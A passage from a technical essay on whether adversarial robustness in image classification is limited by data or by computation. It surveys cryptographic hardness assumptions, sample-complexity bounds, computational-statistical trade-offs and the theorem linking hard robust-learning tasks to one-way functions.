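where w is the hidden direction, e a small Gaussian error and γ a scaling factor. The vectors for which z is close to 0 lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to w, much like the data in the hidden-direction task. Bruna and colleagues proved that, for γ of at least 2√d, an efficient algorithm for this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, which cryptographers believe to be hard. They presented the result as addressing the question that Bubeck and colleagues had left open. However, the layers in the 2018 task are unevenly spaced, farther apart and stacked along many directions at once, so the support is by close analogy.

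### Factoring and the undisclosed weaknesses

The hardness of the Blum–Blum–Shub task depends on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which fails if anyone can factor large numbers efficiently. RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, set as factoring tests. In September 2026, Eric Lu and then Stephen Weis used AI coding agents to raise the public record for factoring these numbers from 829 bits to 862 and then 896. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

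These records are for numbers of particular sizes. The best published method for large numbers, the number field sieve, takes roughly exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps to factor N. By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much as an 896-bit one. Better hardware makes it practical to factor larger numbers, but the number of steps still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits.

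Unpublished findings raise a more serious doubt. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, the systems that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers.

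Outsiders have tried to infer which systems are affected by reading an advisory that the US National Security Agency published three days earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected, and notes that the agency does not single out RSA, the encryption system based on factoring. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected, according to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, thinks the public wording is not enough to tell which systems are affected, because the agency's older guidance already recommended the same curves and RSA key sizes.

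None of the six tasks uses elliptic curves. A polynomial-time factoring algorithm would break the hardness assumption behind the Blum–Blum–Shub task, and the public statements do not rule one out. But the agency still accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew of such an algorithm.

### Lattices and noisy codes

The parity-check task assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, and its version with integers modulo q assumes that learning with errors is hard. Both tasks use the plain form of the problem, in which the random vectors have no special pattern. Deployed encryption systems usually rely on structured forms called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which an algebraic pattern links the entries and makes the keys smaller.

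In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), computer scientist Scott Aaronson described its running time as quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent is a power of log n. For example, when n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, far more than n³ but far less than 2ⁿ. Aaronson added in a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), that the running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the lattice's rank, another measure of its size.

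The algorithm does not affect the plain problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The joint statement of 5 December describes the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated to this work.

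Two other results from 2026 do concern plain learning with errors. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm that takes 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps when either the errors are small or the modulus q is very large. This is only slightly less than exponential, and far from polynomial, because ln ln n grows extremely slowly, from about 1.9 at n = 1,000 to 2.6 at n = 1,000,000.

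The other result, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026), would go much further. This preliminary draft from July claims an algorithm that would solve various plain lattice problems in polynomial time on a quantum computer. Four months later, Aaronson still described generic lattice problems as apparently unbroken. If the draft is right, the argument in *Continuous LWE* no longer gives good reason to believe the problem is hard, because it relies on efficient quantum algorithms for lattice problems being unlikely. The later proof in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) would be unaffected, because it reduces ordinary learning with errors to the continuous version without quantum steps. Finding hidden directions could then still be hard for classical computers if learning with errors is.

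Learning parity with noise has a well-known attack that is faster than exhaustive search. A solver can pick n sums at random and recover the n secret bits by Gaussian elimination, which requires all n sums to be correct. If about one in √n of the sums is wrong, the chance of this is (1 − 1/√n)ⁿ, or about e^(−√n), so the solver needs about e^√n attempts. For n = 900 this is about 10¹³, within reach of a large computer, while for n = 10,000 it is about 10⁴³. The low noise that permits an efficient robust classifier also makes the task easier to break, although the attack is still not polynomial.

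### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

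The new algorithm doesn't necessarily threaten one-way functions. Inverting a function is a search problem that anyone can translate into 3-SAT, but the translation needs a variable for every intermediate step of the computation. If a function of n bits takes n² steps to compute, the formula has about n² variables, and the new algorithm is then slower than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, for which the new algorithm gives no improvement.

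The algorithm beats exhaustive search for any function that can be computed in only about n steps, so no such function can be exponentially hard to invert. It can still be one-way, because one-wayness requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm inverts the function.

A proof that P = NP would rule out all one-way functions. The question was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes P and NP differ but does not expect to live to see a proof.

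### Which tasks depend on what

The existence of one-way functions is the safest of the cryptographic assumptions, because it follows from any of the others. If someone found a fast way to factor, the keyed-function task could still be built from learning with errors.

| Task | What its hardness needs | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | Nothing for statistical queries; a separate assumption for all algorithms | Proof stands; lattice reduction succeeds only with almost no noise |
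| Blum–Blum–Shub | Quadratic residuosity | No public polynomial-time classical attack; undisclosed findings leave some doubt |
| Keyed function | Any one-way function | Stands unless every candidate fails |
| Parity checks | Learning parity with low noise | Best simple attack takes about e^√n attempts |
| Parity checks, integers modulo q | Plain learning with errors | Subexponential classical attack, not polynomial |
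| Function hard on average | Nothing, for a random function | Proved |
| Repeated bits | A family of rules that is hard to learn | Stands if one-way functions exist |

### From growing inputs to a fixed image

Even if a hardness assumption is secure, we can conclude little from it about images of one particular size, because the theorems do not specify the input length at which every polynomial-time algorithm starts to fail. For example, the bound for hidden directions is 2^(dᶜ) queries, where c is a positive constant that Bubeck and colleagues do not specify. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so the bound would be about 5 × 10¹⁶ queries if c were 0.5, but about five if c were 0.1.

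The gap between asymptotic results and practical sizes also affects algorithms. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a size that no computer could store. The refutation overturned a central hypothesis, but its algorithm does not speed up any 3-SAT calculation that anyone could run. Similarly, Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the structured-lattice algorithm matters only for extremely large degrees, whereas the standardised systems use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. By contrast, the factoring records showed that numbers of a fixed size could be broken, but did not change what is known about the asymptotic difficulty of factoring.

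For a problem of fixed size, cryptographers estimate how much computation the best known attack needs and choose keys that make it infeasible. The same approach can produce a hard task small enough to fit in a CIFAR-10 image. A designer could set 128 of the image's 3,072 numbers to 0 or 1 at random, encrypt those 128 bits with the standard cipher AES under a secret 128-bit key, and store one bit of the result in another number, inverted for class 1. One more number could reveal the class by differing between classes by a single brightness step. An attacker who can change each number by the usual limit of 8/255 can erase that clue but cannot turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere, so anyone with the key can still classify every image. Once the clue is erased, a learner without the key would have to predict the cipher's output, and no published attack on AES does much better than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

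## How much data robust learning needs, and what each explanation predicts

Learners fail at the hard tasks described so far even with plenty of examples. The rival explanation, world 3, is that real networks have too few examples. Theorists have proved that robust learning needs about as much data as ordinary learning, moderately more, or exponentially more, depending on the setting. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how many tasks the learner might face.

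### Two Gaussian clouds

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centered at θ and −θ. Each example is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where the label y is randomly +1 or −1. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, while σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise in each coordinate is therefore much larger than the signal.

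A single example is still enough for ordinary learning. The learner multiplies the example x by its label y to get a weight vector w, and classifies a new input x′ by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x′⟩. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. The signal contributes about 10,000 to the inner product, because the contributions from all the coordinates have the same sign. The noise mostly cancels and typically contributes about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong on fewer than one input in 10,000.

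Now suppose an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to 0.5, a tenth of the noise. The best attack on a linear classifier moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Most of each weight is noise from the one training example, and this sum is about 40,000. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 20,000, twice the signal, and reverses nearly every answer.

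With 25 examples, the learner can average the vectors yx, which reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The sum of the absolute values falls to about 11,700, so the same attack shifts the score by only about 5,800 and almost every input keeps its correct label. Noisy weights do little harm on ordinary inputs because their effects cancel, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for budgets ε up to a small constant, the averaging classifier is robust once the number of examples reaches a constant times ε²√d.

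No other learner can do much better. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues drew the coordinates of θ from a standard Gaussian and considered what n examples reveal about it. They give a best estimate m of θ, with some uncertainty. Given those examples, new inputs from one class are distributed around m, and new inputs from the other class have a distribution of the same shape around −m. An attacker who subtracts m from inputs in the first class and adds it to inputs in the second makes the two distributions identical, so the learner can do no better than chance.

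This attack stays within the budget if no coordinate of m is larger than ε. A typical coordinate of m has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d coordinates exceeds this by a factor of about √(2 ln d). Since σ² is proportional to √d, the attack works whenever n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. This limit is purely statistical, because the two clouds coincide and no amount of computing can separate them. The attacker uses the same shift for every input in a class and against every learner. Similarly, a change designed to fool one real network often fools another.

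The extra data requirement depends on the kind of noise. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are +1 or −1, each matching the class pattern with a probability slightly above one half, as in Nakkiran's example, where the probability is 0.51. One training example is again enough for ordinary learning, and it is also enough for robust learning against any budget below 1 if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1. Linear classifiers, which cannot round, still need many more for robust learning.

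*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 77 papers on training data and robustness and concluded that robust models need more examples than models that are merely accurate. It also noted that most of the proofs use simple artificial distributions such as these two. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the Gaussian model would explain a moderate need for extra data, but photographs do not follow Gaussian distributions.

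### An upper bound from the number of possible tasks

Bubeck and colleagues proved that a learner with unlimited computing power does not need very many examples to learn robustly if the family of possible tasks is not too large. Suppose that every task in the family has a robust classifier, and let F be a list containing one such classifier for each task. The learner measures the robust error of every classifier in F on the training examples and chooses the one with the lowest error.

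The proof is short when the right classifier makes no robust errors at all. Let δ′ be the robust error that we are willing to accept. A classifier with a higher error than this gets each random example right, under every permitted change, with a probability below 1 − δ′. It therefore gets all n examples right with a probability below (1 − δ′)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−δ′n). There are at most |F| such bad classifiers, so the chance that any of them gets a perfect score is at most |F| · e^(−δ′n). This is below 1/3 once

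n ≥ (ln |F| + ln 3) / δ′

Any classifier with a perfect score on that many examples is probably good enough. For 2¹⁰⁰ possible tasks and a robust error of 1%, about 7,000 examples suffice, although the learner may have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers. If the best available classifier has a robust error δ above zero, Bubeck and colleagues show that a number of examples proportional to (δ + δ′)/δ′² · log |F| is enough to get an error of at most δ + δ′.

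The bound on the number of examples depends only on the logarithm of the number of tasks. In the Gaussian model there are essentially 2^d tasks, so the bound is proportional to d, although only √d examples are needed. For the hidden-direction task, a number of examples proportional to d is also enough. Degwekar and colleagues summarised the result as a gap between robust and ordinary learning that is at most linear in the dimension. This is true for families of about 2^d tasks, but larger families can have larger gaps.

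The same bound applies to world 3, where an efficient robust classifier exists. If the classifier's program fits into s bits, there are at most about 2ˢ candidates, so a number of examples proportional to s is enough. An efficient program's length is at most polynomial in the input size, so world 3 may require a large polynomial number of examples but never an exponential one. The line between worlds 3 and 4 therefore depends on how many examples we count as too many.

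### How few is few?

For photographs, nobody has a finite list of possible tasks. Bubeck and colleagues therefore extended the bound to infinite families by choosing a finite list that includes a task close to each one in the family. A task is close to a listed one if we can turn it into that one by moving a small part of the probability any distance and the rest only a short distance. Moving an input a short distance uses up some of the classifier's tolerance, so the learned classifier is slightly less robust than the best one.

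They applied this to data from a generative network, which turns random noise into examples such as pictures of cats. The network has m weights between −B and B, and ℓ layers with at most d units each. To make the list finite, they rounded every weight to a multiple of some small step α. An error in one weight can grow by a factor of up to dB in each layer, or (dB)^ℓ in all, so α has to be about (dB/δ)^(−ℓ), up to a constant in the exponent, to keep the final error below δ. With one network for each of two classes, there are about (2B/α)^(2m) combinations of rounded weights. The logarithm of this number, which determines how many examples the learner needs, is of order

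m · ℓ · log(dB/δ)

For a network with 50 million weights and 50 layers, with d = 3,072, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 12.6 and the product is about 32 billion. This is more than 600,000 times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, even without an unspecified constant and a factor that grows as the permitted error shrinks.

Counting programs gives a similar number. If some network with 50 million 16-bit weights classifies photographs robustly, its description is 800 million bits long. The formula for finite lists then gives about 55 billion examples for a robust error of 1%.

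When Bubeck and colleagues write that relatively few examples suffice, they mean a polynomial number, which can still be far more than anyone has. Both figures are upper bounds, and real images may need far fewer examples. But the theorem does not show that 50,000 images, or 50 million, contain enough information to identify a robust classifier. It is good evidence against robust learning needing exponentially many examples, and weak evidence against the practical form of world 3, in which researchers would succeed if they had a thousand times as many photographs.

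### A task that needs exponentially many examples

For their "No Free Robustness" theorem, Prach and Lampert constructed a family of tasks too large for the upper bound to help. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, so they identify a corner of a hypercube. A function φ assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every corner, and the last coordinate is that label multiplied by a small number δ. The learner does not know φ, which could be any of the 2^(2^(d−1)) possible functions.

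Ordinary learning is trivial because the sign of the last coordinate always equals the label. A robust classifier also exists, which rounds the first d − 1 coordinates to +1 or −1 and looks up the label φ assigns to that corner. It withstands every change with an ℓ2 length below 1. But an attacker allowed a change of size δ can set the last coordinate to zero. The learner then has to know the corner's label, and since φ is arbitrary, the labels of other corners contain no information about it.

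We can calculate exactly how well the best learner does against this attack. There are 2^(d−1) corners, so the chance that none of n training examples came from the corner of a new input is (1 − 2^(−(d−1)))ⁿ. In that case the learner guesses and is right half the time. Otherwise it remembers the label. Averaged over all functions φ, its expected accuracy is

1 − ½ · (1 − 2^(−(d−1)))ⁿ

Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7, which keeps the robust accuracy below 51%. For a dataset of 50,000 images like CIFAR-10, d is 23 and the hypercube has about 4.2 million corners.

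| Training examples (d = 23) | Expected accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50.6% |
| 500,000 | 55.6% |
| 4.2 million | 82% |
| 12.6 million | 97.5% |

At first, accuracy rises in proportion to the number of examples, then levels off as fewer corners remain unseen. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of examples needed for a given accuracy.

This result agrees with the upper bound of Bubeck and colleagues. There are 2^(2^(d−1)) possible functions, so log₂ |F| is 2^(d−1), which is exponential in d. For d = 23, log₂ |F| equals the number of corners, about 4.2 million.

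They also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough when the inputs have d coordinates between 0 and 1 and some classifier tolerates an ℓ∞ change of δ. Cutting the space into cells with sides of at most δ gives N = ⌈1/δ⌉^d cells. With 37N examples, at least 99% of new inputs are expected to share a cell with a training example, and copying the label of the nearest training example is then correct even after a change of δ/2. For CIFAR-10 with δ = 8/255, N would be 32^3072, which has more than 4,600 digits. We can therefore conclude little about photographs from this bound, except that a learner that only compares inputs with their nearest neighbours could need far more data than anyone could collect.

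When d is large, the hypercube task belongs to world 2 of the five worlds. A typical φ has no short description, so the robust classifier needs a table with an entry for every corner, and no efficient program can replace that table. The task closely resembles the one Nakkiran built from a function that is hard on average. At d = 23, however, the table takes up only about half a megabyte, so a robust classifier is easy to store and run. The only obstacle is then a lack of examples, as in world 3.

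### The same curve with a secret key

The main difference between the keyed-function task and the hypercube task is that a pseudorandom function replaces the arbitrary φ. If the key has 100 bits, a few hundred examples determine this function. But an efficient learner cannot tell a pseudorandom function from an arbitrary one, so the learner's accuracy under attack follows practically the same curve as before.

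For inputs with 22 random bits, an efficient learner could memorise most of the corners. With 100 random bits, memorising a million examples raises expected accuracy above 50% by less than 10⁻²⁴. As the number of random bits grows, an efficient learner's accuracy stays within a negligible amount of chance for any polynomial number of training examples, n.

A learning curve alone thus cannot show whether a limit is statistical or computational. The two cases differ only for a learner with unlimited computing power. Such a learner could find the key to the keyed function and classify everything correctly, but with an arbitrary φ it could only guess at the unseen corners.

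### When robustness needs no extra data

Two results from 2026 may seem to contradict the Gaussian and hypercube examples. Both use the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, it is about d. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that if a class of VC dimension v contains a perfectly robust classifier, a number of examples proportional to v/η, plus a term for the desired confidence, is enough to reach a robust error of η. This holds for any set of changes the attacker may choose from. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same bound and a matching one for classes without a perfect classifier. Since ordinary learning requires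 the same number of examples in the worst case, robustness increases that number by at most a constant factor.

These worst-case theorems compare the hardest data for ordinary learning with the hardest data for robust learning, whereas Schmidt and colleagues compared the two on the same data. Gaussian clouds are unusually easy for an ordinary learner, which needs one example instead of about d. A robust learner needs about √d, which is still below the worst case. In the hypercube task, the class of all functions on the corners has VC dimension 2^(d−1), so the theorems allow for an exponential number of examples. An ordinary learner avoids needing that many only because the small coordinate reveals the label.

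The two papers are also relevant to world 5, where the data are sufficient but researchers are using the wrong method. Both describe idealised adversarial training as choosing, from a class of classifiers, the one with the lowest robust error on the training set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had shown in 2019 that this method can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1, and that every other method that must output a classifier from the class fails too.

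The new method trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Each classifier may have an adversarial example near a given photograph, but these examples differ from one classifier to another. For any altered photograph, only a small share of the classifiers are wrong, so the majority is right. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether this kind of voting would make real adversarially trained networks more robust.

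The number of classifiers needed for the vote can be very large. Montasser constructed classes of VC dimension v for which any learner that relies on such a training procedure has to run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times. With fewer runs, there is a task on which the learner has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 20%, no matter how many examples it has. The obstacle in these cases is the amount of computing required. For many common classes, including linear classifiers, far fewer runs are enough.

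### When more data makes a hard computation easy

In other tasks, extra data does reduce the computation required. These tasks have a computational-statistical trade-off, which means that a small number of examples is enough in principle but nobody can use them efficiently, while a larger number makes an efficient method possible. *On statistics, computation and scalability* (2013) describes how statisticians can switch to methods that need less computation as a dataset grows, while still controlling the error. In the paper's examples, these methods don't need many more data points.

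Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, construct a learning problem from SAT, which is like 3-SAT except that each condition may involve any number of the n variables. The designer picks a formula that has a solution and encodes its alphabetically first solution with an error-correcting code. Each useful example contains the entire formula and a position i, and its label is the i-th bit of the encoded solution.

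1. With one useful example and unlimited time, the learner reads the formula, solves it by brute force and then knows every label.
2. With a number of examples proportional to n, the learner has seen most of the positions and can simply remember their labels, without solving anything.
3. With only about log n examples, no efficient learner succeeds, assuming that no efficient algorithm solves SAT, even with the help of random choices.

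The third statement holds because a fast learner could be used to solve SAT quickly. Someone with a formula could make up s examples, try all 2ˢ ways of labelling them, and run the learner on each version. One of these labellings is correct, so one run would yield the solution, which is easy to check. If s is about log n, then 2ˢ is polynomial in n and the procedure is efficient.

Blanc and colleagues also had a sharper version, in which a learner with fewer than some constant fraction of n examples needs exponential time. In 2025 that version depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for randomised algorithms, but the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so the version no longer has that support. The version with log n examples is unaffected. Earlier trade-offs, which Decatur, Goldreich and Ron first constructed in 2000, rely on cryptographic assumptions instead.

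The effect also appears in tasks without a hidden puzzle. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) studies linear rules on inputs with n coordinates, at most three of them nonzero. About n/ε² examples determine such a rule up to an error of ε, but the paper's efficient algorithm uses about n²/ε². For n = 1,000 and an error of 10%, these amount to 100,000 and 100 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The paper gives evidence that the smaller number is too few for any efficient algorithm, assuming it is hard to certify that random 3-SAT formulas have no solution.

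A robust-learning task can have the same kind of trade-off. Applying the repeated-bits construction by Gourdeau and colleagues to the SAT task doesn't change the number of examples. Once an attacker can flip the label bit, learning robustly from few examples is computationally intractable, but a learner with many examples can become robust quickly.

A computational explanation is therefore compatible with experiments in which more data makes networks more robust. Such experiments count against the strict cryptographic version of world 4, where no realistic amount of data helps. But they cannot show whether the original dataset lacked the information needed for robustness. There may instead be a trade-off between data and computation, in which the original dataset already contained that information and the extra examples reduced the computation needed to extract it.

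### Predictions for data and computing

Experimenters can vary the amount of data, computing, or both, and the explanations predict different results. In world 3, extra computing helps only until the learner has extracted what the data contain, and after that only new examples help. In a trade-off, extra computing could in principle replace the missing examples, but the amount required may be far more than anyone could use in practice. The two cases may therefore look the same in any experiment that can be run. The clearest way to tell them apart would be to find a slow method that becomes highly robust on a small dataset.

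World 5 makes the least definite predictions about scaling because the result depends on the method used. A poor method may improve with more data or plateau early, so a plateau does not prove cryptographic hardness. Its distinctive prediction is that a better method would succeed with the existing data and a feasible amount of computing.

In the table, "world 4, strict" means that hardness remains for every realistic amount of data. For photographs, the "plateau" in that row would be well above chance, because some clues in the images evidently survive the attack.

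| Explanation | More data, same computing | More computing, same data | More of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 3: too few examples | Robust accuracy rises, as long as there is enough computing to use the new examples | Rises at first, then stops at the statistical limit | Rises furthest |
| World 4, strict: no efficient learner at any realistic data size | Stays on a plateau | Stays on the plateau for any affordable increase | Stays on the plateau |
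| World 4 with a trade-off | Rises once there are enough examples for a faster method | Rises little, unless the increase is enormous | Rises, mainly because of the data |
| World 5: the right method is still unknown | Depends on the current method | Depends on the current method; a better one would succeed with the same data | Depends on the current method; a better one would not need the extra data |

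## Whether natural data could hide a cryptographic problem

Theorists designed all of these tasks to be hard. They chose a secret rule, hid it in the data and attached an easy clue. Critics can fairly object that nobody did this to photographs. Bubeck and colleagues anticipated this objection in May 2018, when they named hardness for natural distributions as the most important open question for their thesis. They also thought it particularly challenging, because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images looks like. A proof of hardness would need an exact description of that distribution.

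Photographs may well contain clues that predict the label and that a small change can erase. It is much less clear whether they also contain a rule that a robust classifier could use but no efficient algorithm could learn.

Changing only the distribution of the inputs can remove the hardness. Lange and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs and classifiers for which, for every r, the probability that an input lies within distance r of the boundary between labels is at most Kr. A method that Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio analysed in 2008 produces a classifier almost as accurate as the best of this kind, but its boundary can be close to a large share of the inputs. The 2026 algorithm by Lange and colleagues avoids this problem and, for small enough r, takes roughly d^(K²/ε²) steps to get within ε of the best error, about as long as ordinary learning. Before this algorithm was discovered, someone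 could have mistaken the learning task for an example of world 4, although it belongs to world 5.

The algorithm is impractical because its exponent is about 100 even for K = 1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It also depends on the Gaussian assumption. Lange and colleagues note that a learner can need exponentially many examples for arbitrary distributions, because the inputs might be widely separated points with arbitrary labels, as in the hypercube task. These results don't settle the question for photographs, which are neither Gaussian noise nor arbitrary points.

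### From a hard task to a one-way function

Degwekar and colleagues asked what would follow if a natural task were hard in this way. They assume the task has two classes and a robust classifier R that is right on at least 90% of inputs under every permitted change. They also assume an efficient attacker P that can alter inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier is right on more than 60% of them. From these assumptions, they prove that one-way functions exist. The proof has four steps, which we can illustrate with photographs of cats and dogs.

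1. Apply P to both classes. This gives a source of altered cats and a source of altered dogs.
2. The two sources are statistically far apart. R answers "dog" for at least 90% of the altered dogs and at most 10% of the altered cats, a difference of at least 0.8.
3. No efficient algorithm can tell them apart well. Any algorithm that could would also be a good classifier for altered pictures. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a difference of only 0.2, for example answering "dog" for 60% of the dogs and 40% of the cats.
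4. A standard result in cryptography turns two such sources into a one-way function, as long as an efficient program can generate samples from both.

Roughly, the function in step 4 takes as input all the random choices used to make the task, the training examples and one altered picture, including whether that picture shows a cat or a dog. It outputs the labelled training examples and the altered picture without its label. Anyone who could recover the choices from the output would find out the label, which no efficient learner can do reliably.

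The two sources also resemble an encryption system. A sender could encrypt a 0 as an altered cat and a 1 as an altered dog. A recipient with R could read most of these bits, while an eavesdropper without it would do little better than guess. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the sender would also need new pictures of both classes, and that there would have to be a way to produce R along with the task. The second requirement may not be feasible when the task comes from nature.

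They call the theorem a "win-win" result because either efficient algorithms can learn robust classifiers or cryptographers gain a new source of one-way functions. They prefer the optimistic reading, world 5, because they would be very surprised to get cryptography out of image classification.

### One attacker against every learner

The theorem assumes that a single attacker P defeats every efficient learner. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their converse. Attackers of real networks usually compute a separate change for each network. Because P is the same for every learner, a learner who knows P in advance can run it on the training images and learn from the results. Robust learning against P is then ordinary learning on altered images. The theorem's assumption would therefore hold for photographs only if there were a collection of slightly altered pictures that people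 can label but no efficient program could learn to label, even from very many labelled examples. The success of attacks tailored to today's networks is not evidence that such a collection exists.

Tailor-made attacks can be combined into one, but the combined attack may be too slow for the proof. If each classifier has an efficient attacker that can defeat it by querying it, then for every time limit T a single attacker defeats all classifiers that run within T. This attacker may need much longer than T, for example T² steps. A one-way function has to be easier to compute than to invert, and here computing it would include running the attacker, which can take longer than the classifiers it defeats. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether vulnerability to tailor-made attacks implies any cryptography. If it does not, photographs could be computationally hard to classify robustly in this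 weaker sense without containing a one-way function, and the argument from surprise would not apply.

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues proved a related theorem for attackers who may send any input, not just a slightly changed one. Defenders may refuse to answer if they detect an attack, so the attacker's inputs must look ordinary to every efficient test. If one attacker can fool every defender limited to a given amount of computing power, there must again be two sources that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. Głuch and colleagues say it is unclear whether these sources would provide a pseudorandom generator, because producing samples requires access to the learning task.

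### Data that nobody can generate by program

The converse theorem has the same difficulty in step 4, which requires an efficient program that generates the data. Nakkiran's task with a random function shows why this condition is necessary. The task is hard without any unproved assumption, so applying the theorem to it would prove that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P differs from NP. The theorem does not apply because no efficient program can generate the task's data.

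Photographs come from physical processes that a computer might in principle be able to simulate in a reasonable time, but nobody has a program that reproduces the true distribution of photographs. An image generator trained on photographs might not reproduce it either, because it could miss the part that makes the task hard. In the keyed-function task, for instance, a program that has seen many examples but lacks the key cannot reliably produce correct new ones. There might therefore be a computational limit in natural images that cryptographers could not write down as a function.

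### Hardness well above chance

Real networks do far better than chance under attack, unlike efficient learners in most of the artificial tasks. This difference matters less to the theorem than it may seem, because the theorem does not require accuracy at chance. Let a be the accuracy of the robust classifier on altered inputs from two equally common classes, and c the highest accuracy that any efficient learner can reach. Degwekar and colleagues note that the result behind step 4 works for other constants too, under a condition that amounts to

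(2a − 1)² > 2c − 1

| Accuracy of the robust classifier (a) | The theorem applies if every efficient learner stays below (c) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 98% |

Suppose that nine out of ten pictures contain a clue that survives the attack, and that the label of the tenth depends on a hidden rule like the keyed function. An efficient learner would reach about 95% accuracy by guessing on the hard pictures, while someone with the key would be right every time. This task would still yield a one-way function, so even a small gap in accuracy can come from a cryptographic problem.

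However, the limit on c has to hold for every efficient algorithm, including ones nobody has invented. The current record is not such a limit, and it has risen since 2018.

Some kinds of hardness fall outside the theorem. If people were right on 90% of altered pictures and no efficient learner could exceed 85%, the condition would fail. Learning might also take polynomial time but still be far too slow in practice. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as efficient, yet for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image it would need more than 10³⁴ steps. This could explain why real networks fail, but it would not imply any one-way function in the usual sense, so it would not be surprising in the way Degwekar and colleagues have in mind.

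A trade-off between data and computation is a less certain exception. The theorem assumes that the learner can draw as many examples as it can process, so it does not directly cover a task that is intractable with 50,000 images but easy with 50 billion. But the same proof works for a fixed number of examples if a learner with unlimited time could learn the task from them. Random tasks of this kind also yield a one-way function if they are hard and a program can generate them.

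### Image recognition as a basis for security

Surprise alone is weak evidence, and cryptographers have tried to base security on image recognition. In 2003, *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Manuel Blum (co-inventor of the Blum–Blum–Shub generator) and colleagues, described tests that most people passed and programs of the time failed, such as reading a distorted word. The paper defined a CAPTCHA as a cryptographic protocol whose hardness assumption is based on an unsolved problem in AI.

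One proposed family of problems closely resembles robust classification. A program picks a labeled image and applies a random distortion, and the solver must give the label of the original. The program can easily generate these puzzles with their answers because it has the label before it distorts the image.

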